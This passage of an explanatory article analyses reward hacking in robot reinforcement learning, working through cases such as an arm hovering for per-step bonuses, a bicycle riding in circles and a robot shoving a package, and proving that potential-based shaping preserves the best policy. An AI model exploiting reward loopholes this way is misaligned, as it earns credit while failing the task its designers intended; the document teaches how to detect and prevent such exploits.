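# Reward hacking under dense reward shaping in robot reinforcement learning, and potential-based shaping as a remedy

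## Rewards, returns and shaping in robot learning

Reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other agent, by trial and error. The robot acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to increase the total reward. The robot doesn't need to be shown how to do the task, but someone has to write the reward. This is hard in manipulation, the branch of robotics in which arms and hands pick up, push and assemble things, because a reward for success alone often comes too rarely to learn from. Engineers therefore add small rewards along the way, such as one for bringing the gripper close to the object, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping can speed up learning a great deal, but it can also lead to reward hacking, in which the robot earns a high training reward while failing at what the designer wanted, for instance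 by collecting the small rewards and never completing the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that shaping rewards of one particular form, known as potential-based shaping, leave the best behaviour unchanged.

### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount factor γ. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for real robots from a few demonstrations, describes manipulation in these terms.

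A state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, the program describes a block-lifting scene by the arm's joint positions and velocities, the cube's position and orientation, and the offset from the cube to the gripper. An action is one command to the motors. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026), a seven-jointed arm picked up a red block. A typical action was eight numbers, seven for the joints and one to open or close the gripper, with a new action every 40 milliseconds. A process is "Markov" if the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Most of the theory assumes full states, but a camera image usually isn't one, because the arm may hide the object or the image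 may not show whether the fingers have a firm hold.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training is a search for a good policy. The robot usually practises in episodes, each of which runs from a starting position to some end, and the score of an episode is its return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, usually just below 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99 in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route is worth slightly more. Discounting also keeps the return finite when an episode has no end. We can also interpret γ as the probability that the interaction continues for one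 more step. At γ = 0.99, the robot in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, or four seconds at 40 milliseconds per step.

Some states, called terminal states, end the episode. In reinforcement learning theory, a terminal state leads only back to itself and yields zero reward from then on, so the return from it is zero. Robot benchmarks differ on whether success is terminal. In the simulated picking task of Azimi and colleagues, a successful lift ends the episode. In robosuite, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, an episode runs for exactly 1,000 steps by default, whether or not the robot lifts the cube. This difference changes what a policy can earn when rewards arrive at every step.

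Two further functions do most of the work in the theory. The value V(s) of a policy is the return it can expect, on average, from state s. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its usual rule from then on. For the best possible policy these are V\* and Q\*, and they satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) ], where V\*(s′) is the largest Q\*(s′, a′) over all actions a′

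The optimal value of an action, Q\*, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming the robot acts optimally afterwards. Once Q\* is known, the robot can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q\* in each state. This choice depends only on the ranking of actions within each state.

A small corridor example, also from Murphy, illustrates the equation. Three cells stand in a column, and stepping down out of the lowest one gives a reward of 1. From the middle cell, with γ = 0.9, stepping down is worth 0.9 and stepping up is worth 0.73, since the detour takes two extra steps. With γ = 1, both are worth 1 because the agent can always come back, so the values do not favor the shorter route.

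### Sparse rewards

The reward that defines the task, here called the task reward R, is most often 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In a picking task from *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), for example, the arm receives 1 for picking up a block and placing it within 0.05 units of a target. A reward given only at such rare events is called sparse. The success detector checks whether the reward should be given. In simulation it may be code that reads the block's position, while on a real robot it may be a trained image classifier, as in the HIL-SERL system that *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) cites as an example.

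The trouble with a sparse reward shows up in the arithmetic of learning. One common rule, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate of V for each state and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where η is a small step size and s′ is the state that followed. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. Until the first success r is zero and so are both values, which makes the whole bracket zero, and nothing changes. Ten thousand failed episodes teach this rule no more than ten do. When a success does come, the rule raises the value of the state just before it, and further visits must carry that value back towards the start. Practical algorithms spread the news faster than this, but none of them can spread news that has not arrived.

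In manipulation, the wait for a reward can be very long. To lift a block, an arm has to lower its open fingers around it, close them, and rise without letting go, and random motor commands rarely produce this sequence. *RoboBallet* (2025), which trains teams of arms to reach many targets without colliding, notes that random exploration is unlikely to find its sparse reward early in training. Even after a success, the temporal credit assignment problem remains, which Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, considers perhaps the biggest challenge of all. The arm may have issued several hundred commands, and the single reward of 1 at the end does not show which of them helped.

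*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) compared a new method with standard algorithms on six tasks for a simulated drone and arm. On the Unlock task, the new method succeeded 87.67% of the time, while PPO and SAC, two of the most widely used algorithms, never succeeded. The standard algorithms came close to it on only two of the six tasks. Both mainly required reaching one goal in time, and the paper attributes the result to dense rewards being easy to design for such tasks. The difficulty may therefore lie as much in designing a good dense reward for tasks with contact and long sequences as in learning without one.

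Many recent works on robots still rely on sparse rewards alone, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026). Their attraction is that, if the success detector is right, the robot can earn the reward only by doing the task. Some methods also make sparse rewards easier to learn from without changing the reward. *RoboBallet* used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed episode as if some of the targets had been at points the arms passed through, so that the episode becomes an example of success at a different problem. This did about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward. The method suits reaching, because any point on the arm's path can serve as a target afterwards. It seems less promising for lifting, because an episode in which the arm never moved the block can't be relabeled as a successful lift.

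### A dense reward, term by term

A dense reward arrives at every step, or nearly so. For picking up an object it normally has one term for each stage of the job. The Lift task in robosuite, in which an arm must raise a cube from a table, is a plain specimen:

- Reaching pays between 0 and 1, and more the closer the gripper is to the cube.
- Grasping pays 0.25 while the arm is holding the cube, and otherwise nothing.
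- Lifting pays 1 once the cube is off the table.

The maximum reward is 2.25 per step, which the program then rescales to 1. The sparse version of the same task gives 2.25 for a lifted cube and zero otherwise. In this literature's terms, the reward for lifting the cube is the task reward R, and the rewards for reaching and grasping are a shaping reward F. The robot trains on their sum, R + F, which is called the shaped reward.

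The reaching term needs a formula that turns a distance into a score. The SAPIEN tutorial uses

reaching = 1 − tanh(10 × distance)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With distances in metres, a gripper 30 cm from the cube scores about 0.005, one at 10 cm scores 0.24, at 5 cm 0.54, and at 1 cm 0.90. The curve is steepest near the object, where precision counts, and almost flat far away, where the arm gets little guidance. The tutorial's lifting term is the height of the cube above its resting place divided by 2 cm. It is zero on the table, reaches 1 at 2 cm, and goes on growing with height.

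Designers then choose weights, which vary between tasks. In the cube-picking task of *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulator for robots that learn from images, the gripper's closeness to the box and the box's closeness to the target each have weight 5, but the second counts only once the gripper has reached the box. Success adds a bonus of 10. Azimi and colleagues gave their heaviest weight, 8, to the distance between gripper and block. They gave 4 to bringing the block towards a point 20 cm above its start, 2 to lift success, and 0.25 to keeping clear of the floor. Under their formulas, a gripper that has only reached the block scores about two thirds of the maximum. In robosuite the corresponding share is 44%. Weighting reaching heavily makes sense because an arm must learn to reach the block before it can learn to lift it, but it also makes a large part of the score available without lifting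 anything.

These rewards also differ in how they use that score. Most give the robot its current score at every step. Azimi and colleagues instead rewarded only improvement. At each step, the arm received the amount by which its score exceeded its best earlier score in the episode, or zero if it did not. An arm that stays where it is receives no further reward under this rule.

Some dense rewards come from learned models instead of hand-written formulas. Researchers train these models on videos of people or recordings of robots, and use them to estimate from images how far a task has progressed. This saves writing reward terms for each new task, but the model's errors carry over into the reward. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* warns that a wrong estimate of progress can lead a policy to states that look right in the image but are not successes.

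### Where the word comes from

"Shaping" is a term from animal training. In 1943, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl by striking a ball with its beak. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, describes this as Skinner's first attempt at shaping by hand, in which a person watches the animal and rewards each closer approximation to the desired behaviour. The word first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". One of the article's examples is teaching a dog to hold its head high. The trainer sights a line on the wall and gives the dog food whenever its head rises above it. When that happens often enough, the trainer picks a higher line and rewards the dog only for raising its head above the new one.

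Reinforcement learning researchers had taken up shaping by the 1990s, among them Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, whose 1998 simulated bicycle became well known for riding in circles. Laud explains the motive with the example of a laboratory animal learning to press a lever. The animal may take a long time to press the lever by accident, so a trainer gets the behaviour sooner by feeding it for approaching the lever. In a learning program, the equivalent of this extra food is an artificial reward added to the task's own reward.

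Skinner's trainer stops rewarding the easy version of a behavior once the animal has mastered it. In a typical robot reward, however, the reaching term stays in force throughout training, and the arm can collect it at every step while it stays near the object. Parr (2024) touches on the reason in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides, saying that constantly adjusting the rewards may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but that it is not clear anyone could or should do it with a robot. The improvement-only rule of Azimi and colleagues is closer to Skinner's procedure than most, because each new best score raises the standard for further reward, as a higher line on the wall did for Skinner's animal.

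### The grasp example

A case small enough to solve by hand is useful for comparing rewards. An arm beside an object has two actions. It can hover, which changes nothing, or attempt a grasp. An attempt succeeds with probability p, which gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. If it fails, the object is permanently lost, for example by rolling off the table, and the arm can receive no further reward. The discount factor is 0.99.

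There is also a progress score, which might come from a distance formula or a learned model. It is 0.9 beside the object, 1 on success and 0 once the object is lost. The 0.9 is realistic, since SAPIEN's formula gives that value at a distance of 1 cm. For now, the reward does not include the score.

Under the task reward alone, an immediate attempt has an expected return of p. Hovering pays nothing and brings the arm back to the same choice one step later, so an arm that hovers for k steps and then attempts can expect 0.99ᵏ × p. With p = 0.1 that is 0.1 for attempting at once, 0.099 after one step of hovering and about 0.037 after a hundred. An arm that hovers for ever gets zero. In terms of the value functions:

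Q\*(beside, attempt) = p

Q\*(beside, hover) = 0.99 × V\*(beside) = 0.99p

Attempting is therefore better than hovering for every p above 0, even if the arm drops the object nine times in ten. In the example p is fixed, so the same chance of success is worth more now than later. A real arm might use the time spent hovering to line up a better grasp, which would raise p.

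## How per-step rewards come to pay for the wrong behaviour

In the grasp example so far, only success pays, and the arm does best to attempt a grasp at once, however poor its odds. Suppose the designer now adds a bonus of 0.1 for each step that the arm spends hovering beside the object. The bonus arrives at every step, and to an arm that hovers for ever it is worth

0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.99² × 0.1 + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

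A grasp earns at most 1, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to hover without touching the object, which gives a task return of zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls reward hacking a daily practical issue and formally defines a reward function as hackable when optimising it can decrease the true reward. The hovering bonus meets this definition because optimising it reduces the task return from p to zero. This bonus is faulty because it rewards the robot for being in a particular place. Other dense rewards are faulty because they reward progress without penalising lost progress, or because they reward something measurable that usually, but not necessarily, accompanies the task. These faults need different fixes.

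### Payment for being somewhere

The bonus doesn't have to be large. If the arm can grasp with certainty, one more step of hovering delays a reward of 1 by one step, which costs 1% of it, or 0.01. Any bonus above 0.01 more than covers that cost. The arm then faces exactly the same choice at the next step, with the same answer, so it never gets round to grasping. For a grasp that succeeds with probability p, hovering wins whenever

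bonus > (1 − γ) × p

With p = 0.1 a bonus of just over 0.001 is enough. Raising γ to 0.999 divides these thresholds by ten.

Hovering for a while and then grasping is not optimal either, because the return keeps rising the longer the arm hovers. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and a grasp that is certain to succeed, hovering for k steps before grasping has a return of 10 − 9 × 0.99ᵏ. The return is 1 for grasping at once, 1.09 after one step of hovering, 1.86 after ten and 6.71 after a hundred, and it approaches 10 as k increases.

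All of this assumes the episode has no time limit and ends on success. Even a single benchmark can end its episodes in different ways. *AnyBody* (2025), a set of manipulation tasks for different robot bodies, runs its reaching task for a fixed time, so the arm has to stay at the target instead of brushing past it, but stops its pushing task as soon as the object crosses the boundary on the goal side. The table gives the results for a bonus of 0.1 and a certain grasp under each arrangement.

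| Episode | Grasping at once | Hovering throughout | Bonus at which hovering throughout draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, success ends it | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 steps, success ends it | 1 | 6.34 | 0.016 |
| No time limit, success pays 1 per step | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 steps, success pays 1 per step | 63.4 | 6.34 | 1 |

Limiting episodes to 100 steps barely helps. Grasping at once beats hovering to the end only if the limit is ten steps or fewer, which is less than half a second at 40 milliseconds per step. If the arm's policy observes the current time step, the best strategy under the 100-step limit is to hover for 99 steps and grasp on the last one. This gives a return of 6.67 and a perfect success rate, but wastes nearly all of every episode.

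Letting success go on paying makes much more difference. Hovering now competes with an equally long stream of larger payments, and the comparison comes down to 0.1 per step against p per step. The arm should attempt the grasp if p is above 0.1 and hover if it is below, with or without the time limit. This is a real improvement, but it protects a skilled arm better than a clumsy one. Early in training p may well be 0.01, and at that level of skill hovering is still the better choice. An arm that only hovers gets no practice at grasping, so its p may never rise. (A learner can also get stuck hovering when grasping would already pay more, which is a separate problem.)

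The most obvious repair, a bigger prize for success, has the same difficulty. If success ends the episode, a prize B beats hovering only when p × B exceeds 10, where p is the probability that the grasp works. B must therefore exceed 10 if the grasp always works, 100 if it works one time in ten, and 1,000 if it works one time in a hundred. The designer has to choose B before knowing how p will change. Parr says that, in general, such balancing might work but is tricky in practice.

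The example is harsher than many real tasks in that a failed grasp loses the object for good. When an arm fumbles a cube on a table, the cube usually stays within reach, so the attempt loses only a step or two of bonus. The incentive to hover is strongest when a failed attempt can forfeit later reward.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Episodes lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The per-step reward was 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. In some trials, the arm held on to the brick and did not stack it. They attribute this to a gap between the end of the grasping reward and the start of the stacking reward.

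The arithmetic resembles that of the grasp example. Successful stacking policies had returns above 100 over 150 steps, so a finished stack must have kept earning reward. The reward per step is 0.25 for holding the brick, 1 for a finished stack, and 0 for a brick that tumbles out of reach. Placing the brick is therefore worthwhile only if it works more than about one time in four, and the threshold is somewhat higher if there are unrewarded steps between letting go and success.

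The reward that is easiest to exploit on paper can still be the one that works, so it would be wrong to conclude that Popov and colleagues should have given smaller intermediate rewards. With the task reward alone, the arm did not learn the full task. With rewards for reaching and grasping added, it learned to grasp but got no further. Only the most generous scheme solved the task from the ordinary starting positions. That scheme also rewarded bringing the held brick closer to the stacking position, with the reward rising from 0.25 to 0.5 per step, so by the arithmetic above it made holding the brick in the right place more rewarding. It presumably worked because it led the arm to the spot where a stack could happen by accident, and once stacks came often enough, the larger reward for stacking drove the learning.

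The conflict persists in newer systems. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5 write reward code for simulated robots, examine video of the resulting behaviour, and revise the code. One task was a basketball lay-up by a humanoid robot. They consistently found that the reward for catching the ball suppressed exploration of throwing it at the basket. The robot has to let go of the ball to throw it, just as it has to let go of a brick when stacking.

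Some designers avoid hovering by penalising each step. The pushing task in *AnyBody* does this, with a reward at each step equal to minus the object's distance from the goal, and a single reward of 1 on success. But the robot may then gain by ending the episode early. If hovering in the grasp example carried a penalty of 0.1 per step, and the penalty stopped once the object was lost, hovering forever would have a return of −10 and a hopeless attempt only −0.1. The arm would therefore do better by knocking the object off the table. On their real robot, Azimi and colleagues ended an episode if the gripper left the workspace or made more than ten failed grasps. With a per-step penalty, the arm could leave the workspace to avoid further penalties. Their reward for new best scores is never negative, so the arm gains nothing by leaving.

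A penalty that starts partway through a task can likewise stop the robot from completing it. For example, a program might penalize the cube's distance from its target only while the arm is holding the cube, because the arm can't move the cube before then. The arm can then avoid the penalty by never closing its fingers on the cube.

### Payment for progress with no charge for moving back

Rewarding movement towards the goal, instead of presence in a particular place, can still produce the wrong behaviour if movement away from the goal is not penalised. In a well-known example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles of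 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, because it collected rewards while heading roughly towards the goal for about half of each lap and lost none while heading away.

Randløv and Alstrøm, as quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), attribute the bicycle's circling to a reward for progress that it could earn repeatedly. Lecture slides sometimes describe a different reward. In Parr's version, the extra reward is for balancing, and the bicycle circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That would be another case of rewarding a state, as with hovering.

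Klassen also reduces the problem to a few cells in a row with a goal at the far end. Each step earns −1, and the final move into the goal earns 100. To speed up the bicycle, the designer adds 3 for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so taking one of each returns the bicycle to its starting cell with a net gain of 1. With three steps forward before the final move, a direct ride earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Going forward and back once beforehand raises the total to 107. Each repetition adds another 1 without limit, so there is no best time to arrive.

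Klassen's example has no discounting, and adding it can remove the exploit. With γ = 0.99, shuttling back and forth forever has a return of about 51 and the direct ride about 103, so the bicycle should go straight to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the returns are about 501 and 106, so shuttling wins. Whether a rewarded cycle beats the task therefore depends on the planning horizon as well as the size of the goal reward. A designer who tests a reward with a short horizon and then lengthens it may create an exploit without changing the reward.

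The cycle needn't involve travelling. Another old example, which Parr includes in his slides, comes from robot soccer. Goals are rare, so the designer rewards the robot for getting the ball. The robot then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Losing contact carries no penalty, so the robot can collect the reward again with each new touch. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 for a touch on every second step is worth about 5 if the robot continues forever, compared with 1 for a goal.

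In manipulation, the corresponding cycle is to pick something up, drop it and pick it up again. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) documents this in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The reward depended on keeping several internal "needs" low, including a need to grasp. When the needs grew slowly, none of 20 training runs ended in repeated pick-ups, but at a growth rate of 1/30, 18 of 20 did. At a still faster rate, the agents caught in the cycle averaged between 137 and 184 pick-up attempts with empty hands, and picking up and dropping made up roughly half to two thirds of all their actions. Their needs to explore and to open the door stayed almost entirely unmet. *Satisfied, Not Solving* classes the cycle as an outcome of learning and not as the best policy for that reward, whereas in Klassen's bicycle example the cycle does earn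 more reward. A grid world also lacks the physics that makes a real grasp hard to repeat.

Language models make this sort of mistake when they write rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reward code for a larger version of DoorKey. One of its reward functions gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. At their discount factor of 0.99, an unbroken run of such steps yields a discounted total of up to 2, while finishing the task yields at most 1. A model or an engineer could easily overlook this, because a reward of 0.02 looks negligible beside 1. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "reward flooding", one of two recurring failures in their audit of generated rewards. The other was misreading the environment, for example by getting the numbering of the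 actions wrong.

The repair for a paid cycle is to charge for going back what the robot earned by going forward. In Klassen's row of cells, a step back then costs an extra 3, and the forward-and-back pair nets −2, just the price of two wasted steps. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) uses a reward of this kind for a gripper that has to find and lift objects out of granular material. At each step the gripper earns

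20 × [ 1/(d + 0.1) − 1/(d_previous + 0.1) ]

where d is its distance from the object. Moving in from a distance of 0.3 to 0 earns 150 in all, and moving back out loses the same 150. Wherever the gripper wanders in between, the undiscounted total depends only on where it started and where it finished. It can never exceed 200, while retrieving the object pays 800.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that are not differences of a potential. The gripper's reward is nearly such a difference, but it omits the discount factor, so with discounting the rewards no longer cancel exactly. This leaves a small reward for staying in a promising state. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows that, with a learned measure of progress, this leftover reward can make stalling close to success worthwhile.

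### Payment for something that goes along with the task

A reward can correctly penalise every backward step and still measure the wrong thing. Programs compute rewards from measurements such as positions, contacts and speeds, and the designer picks one that normally accompanies the desired behaviour. Training then searches for the easiest way to produce that measurement, which may not involve that behaviour.

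The standard example is the Lego project of 2017. Popov and colleagues counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that this was possible only if the arm was holding it. Height is a fair proxy for holding if the program measures it at the right point on the brick. In one version they calculated the reward from the wrong reference point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised a point that had been near the bottom without any need to hold or lift the brick. Another failure from the same project is harder to attribute to a mistake. The rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that held the brick but was unsuitable for stacking it. The grasping reward correctly identified a grasp but included no term for whether the grip suited stacking.

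More recent designers often try to close such gaps before training starts. *Learning Controlled Separation of Small Objects Between Two Fingers* (2026) trained a robot hand to keep a chosen number of pellets between its fingertips and drop the rest. The basic reward is 1 when the number of pellets touching the forefinger equals the number wanted. This alone would also reward the hand for rolling pellets on to the top of the fingertip or clamping them at its side, so the program also checks that every contact lies on the front. It multiplies the two conditions, so failing either gives a reward of zero.

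*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) changes the training task for a multi-fingered hand instead of the reward formula. Usually the hand approaches an object on a table, a task that tends to need an elaborate reward. Here the hand catches objects dropped into its open palm. Because the objects arrive at varying speeds and angles, the task favours a grip that wraps around the object at many points, and the paper lists less reward hacking among the benefits. This approach is attractive where a good grip is hard to define in code, but it leaves out the problem of reaching the object.

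The richest recent evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, because they scored how each robot did a task separately from whether it succeeded. In one task, they instructed a humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. They compared their system with Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model also writes and revises the reward code but sees only training statistics, not video. GPT-5 wrote the code in both. Under Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target. Under an early reward from their system, it leaned its torso on the package and shoved it. The package arrived every time, but the behaviour scored only 0.30 out of 1 for agreement with the instruction.

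GPT-5 attributed the shoving to the reward for forward motion overshadowing the reward for hand contact. When a reward is a sum of terms, the robot can offset a low value on one term with a high value on another. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the package by the weaker of the two hands' contact values, so pushing with one hand or none earned nothing for movement. After further revisions, the agreement score rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. The drawback of multiplying is that the robot gets no credit for moving the package until it has learned to place both hands, which brings back some of the sparseness that shaping was supposed to remove.

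These scores need careful interpretation because the judge was another language model, GPT-4.1, rating short videos on a five-point scale. The benchmark's original hand-written reward scored just 0.08 on the package task, which is unsurprising because its designer never saw the written instructions, which Lee and colleagues added later. The comparison with Eureka is fairer, since both systems worked from the same text. The task reward would have exposed the flipped brick, which was never stacked, but the thrown package reached its target and passed the success check. Better shaping alone can't rule out failures like the thrown package, because the fault is in the task reward.

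Results were more encouraging on twelve shorter tabletop tasks, where rewards from Eureka scored 0.87 both for agreement with the instruction and for success. The benchmark's hand-written dense rewards scored 0.68 for agreement and 0.74 for success. Both kinds of dense reward did far better than the benchmark's sparse rewards, which scored 0.28 and 0.17. So language models don't seem to write more exploitable rewards than engineers do, at least when the models can revise their rewards after seeing training results.

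### Noticing an exploit during training

The training curve is a poor guide because the reward rises even as the robot learns the wrong behaviour. In robosuite's Lift task, the reward for reaching the cube is 44% of the maximum, so an arm that hovers perfectly for all 1,000 steps collects about 444 out of 1,000. A curve that climbs from zero to 444 looks like a robot halfway to learning the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward.

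Wang and colleagues automated this advice. After a short trial run, their program raised a warning if the average shaped reward was above 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%, and sent the warning back to the language model with the code. On the larger DoorKey task, where the agent had walked in circles, rewards revised using this and other feedback averaged 97.6% success. Rewards written in a single attempt averaged 58.3%, and training without shaping averaged 2.3%.

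It is doubtful how much of that gain came from the warning. When the experiment was repeated without it, with three runs per task, success on DoorKey was 95%, compared with 93% with the warning, and success on a second task rose from 71% to 100%. The likely reason is that the warning gave false alarms, which led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working. A robot that has learned the early stages of a task but not the last one also has a high reward and few successes, so on those two numbers alone it looks the same as a robot that has settled into hovering.

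Watching the behaviour separates the two cases better. Lee and colleagues tested this on the package task and a charger-plugging task, starting from Eureka and adding one component at a time. Letting the language model analyse video of the robot raised average success from 0.55 to 0.83 and agreement with the instruction from 0.35 to 0.82, the largest gain from any single addition. But it takes a lot of computation, because the robot must be retrained with each revised reward before there is any behaviour to watch.

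## Potential-based shaping and the proof that it preserves the best policy

In their 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell asked which changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. They wanted a guarantee that a designer could get from the form of the reward alone, before any training. Utility theory had already shown that multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the best policy, but this doesn't help a robot that earns zero at almost every step, because those rewards stay zero.

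Their own answer uses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number meant to say how promising it is. The shaping reward for a step is the change in that number, with the new value discounted:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A shaping reward F may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. It is potential-based if some function Φ of the state alone satisfies this equation for every transition. The right side of the equation doesn't include the action, so two actions that lead from s to the same s′ earn the same shaping reward.

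*Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input variables for machine learning, restates the 1999 theorem in full. It has two halves:

- Sufficiency: if F is potential-based, every policy that is optimal for the shaped reward R + F is also optimal for the task reward R. The converse holds too, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies.
- Necessity: if F is not potential-based, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward R for which no policy that is optimal for R + F is optimal for R.

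Klassen lists two further conditions that the theorem needs when there is no discounting. There must be a terminal state that yields no more reward, and every policy must eventually reach it with probability 1. The 1999 setting also assumes a finite number of states. A robot arm doesn't satisfy that assumption, but the simpler of the two proofs below doesn't use it.

Parr's claim that everybody changed how they do shaping after this paper is too strong. In robosuite's Lift task, for example, the arm still receives a dense reward at every step for being near the cube.

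### The sum that cancels

Suppose a robot starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Its shaping rewards, each with the discount it carries in the return, are:

First step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first line cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way one line later, and so on down the list. After T steps only the two ends remain:

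total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). An episode that ends gives the same total if the potential is set to zero after the end, a condition the next section discusses. The robot doesn't control where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, and the best policy remains the best. The argument also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel in every possible run and therefore also on average.

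The word "potential" comes from physics, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the analogy exact. The potential energy a weight gains going up a hill depends only on the heights of the bottom and the top, not on the path. Similarly, the total potential-based shaping reward along a trajectory depends on its start and end states, though with discounting it also depends on the number of steps.

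In the grasp example, the progress score can serve as the potential, with Φ = 0.9 beside the object and zero after the episode ends. A step of hovering begins and ends beside the object, so it earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009. Hovering forever earns a discounted total of −0.009 / (1 − 0.99) = −0.9. An attempt earns −0.9 in shaping whether or not it succeeds, plus the task reward of 1 with probability p, so its expected return is p − 0.9. Attempting therefore beats hovering for every p above zero, as it does under the task reward alone.

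The table compares this with the obvious misuse of the same score, giving a reward of 0.9 for every step of hovering. The grasp succeeds one time in ten.

| Behaviour | Task reward alone | Plus 0.9 per step of hovering | Plus shaping with Φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt at once | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Hover for 1 step, then attempt | 0.099 | 0.999 | −0.801 |
| Hover for 100 steps, then attempt | 0.037 | 57.1 | −0.863 |
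| Hover for ever | 0 | 90 | −0.9 |

The last column is the first column minus 0.9 in every row. When the score is used as a potential, the arm loses 1% of 0.9 in reward for each step it waits, and this penalty keeps the rows in the same order.

### From the start state to every state

The telescoping sum compares whole policies from a given start. A second proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, works through the Bellman equation and shows what happens to the value of each action in each state. Start from the equation for the task reward:

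Q\*(s, a) = average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again. The potential Φ(s′) is the same whatever action the robot takes next, so the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

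The middle terms are F. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, it has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal action value under the shaped reward. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so a robot that picks the action with the highest value picks the same one as before.

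Nothing here depends on the policy being optimal. For any policy π, good or bad, the same steps without the maximum give

Q^π under R + F = Q^π under R, minus Φ(s)

and the state values V^π shift by the same amount. For robots this is probably the more useful result, since training almost never ends with an exactly optimal policy, and a theorem about optimal policies alone would leave open what a slightly imperfect one might do. Because the shift is the same for every policy, a policy that falls 0.02 short of the best shaped return also falls exactly 0.02 short of the best task return. In the table, hovering for a hundred steps before attempting costs the arm 0.063 in both the first column and the last. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it in terms of ranking: the order of the returns of all policies stays as it was.

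### What a loop earns

In Klassen's toy bicycle example, the bonus of 3 per step forward becomes harmless once it comes from a potential. Klassen uses no discounting and gives the four cells of the row potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9 as well. Each step back now subtracts 3, so a step forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it does without shaping.

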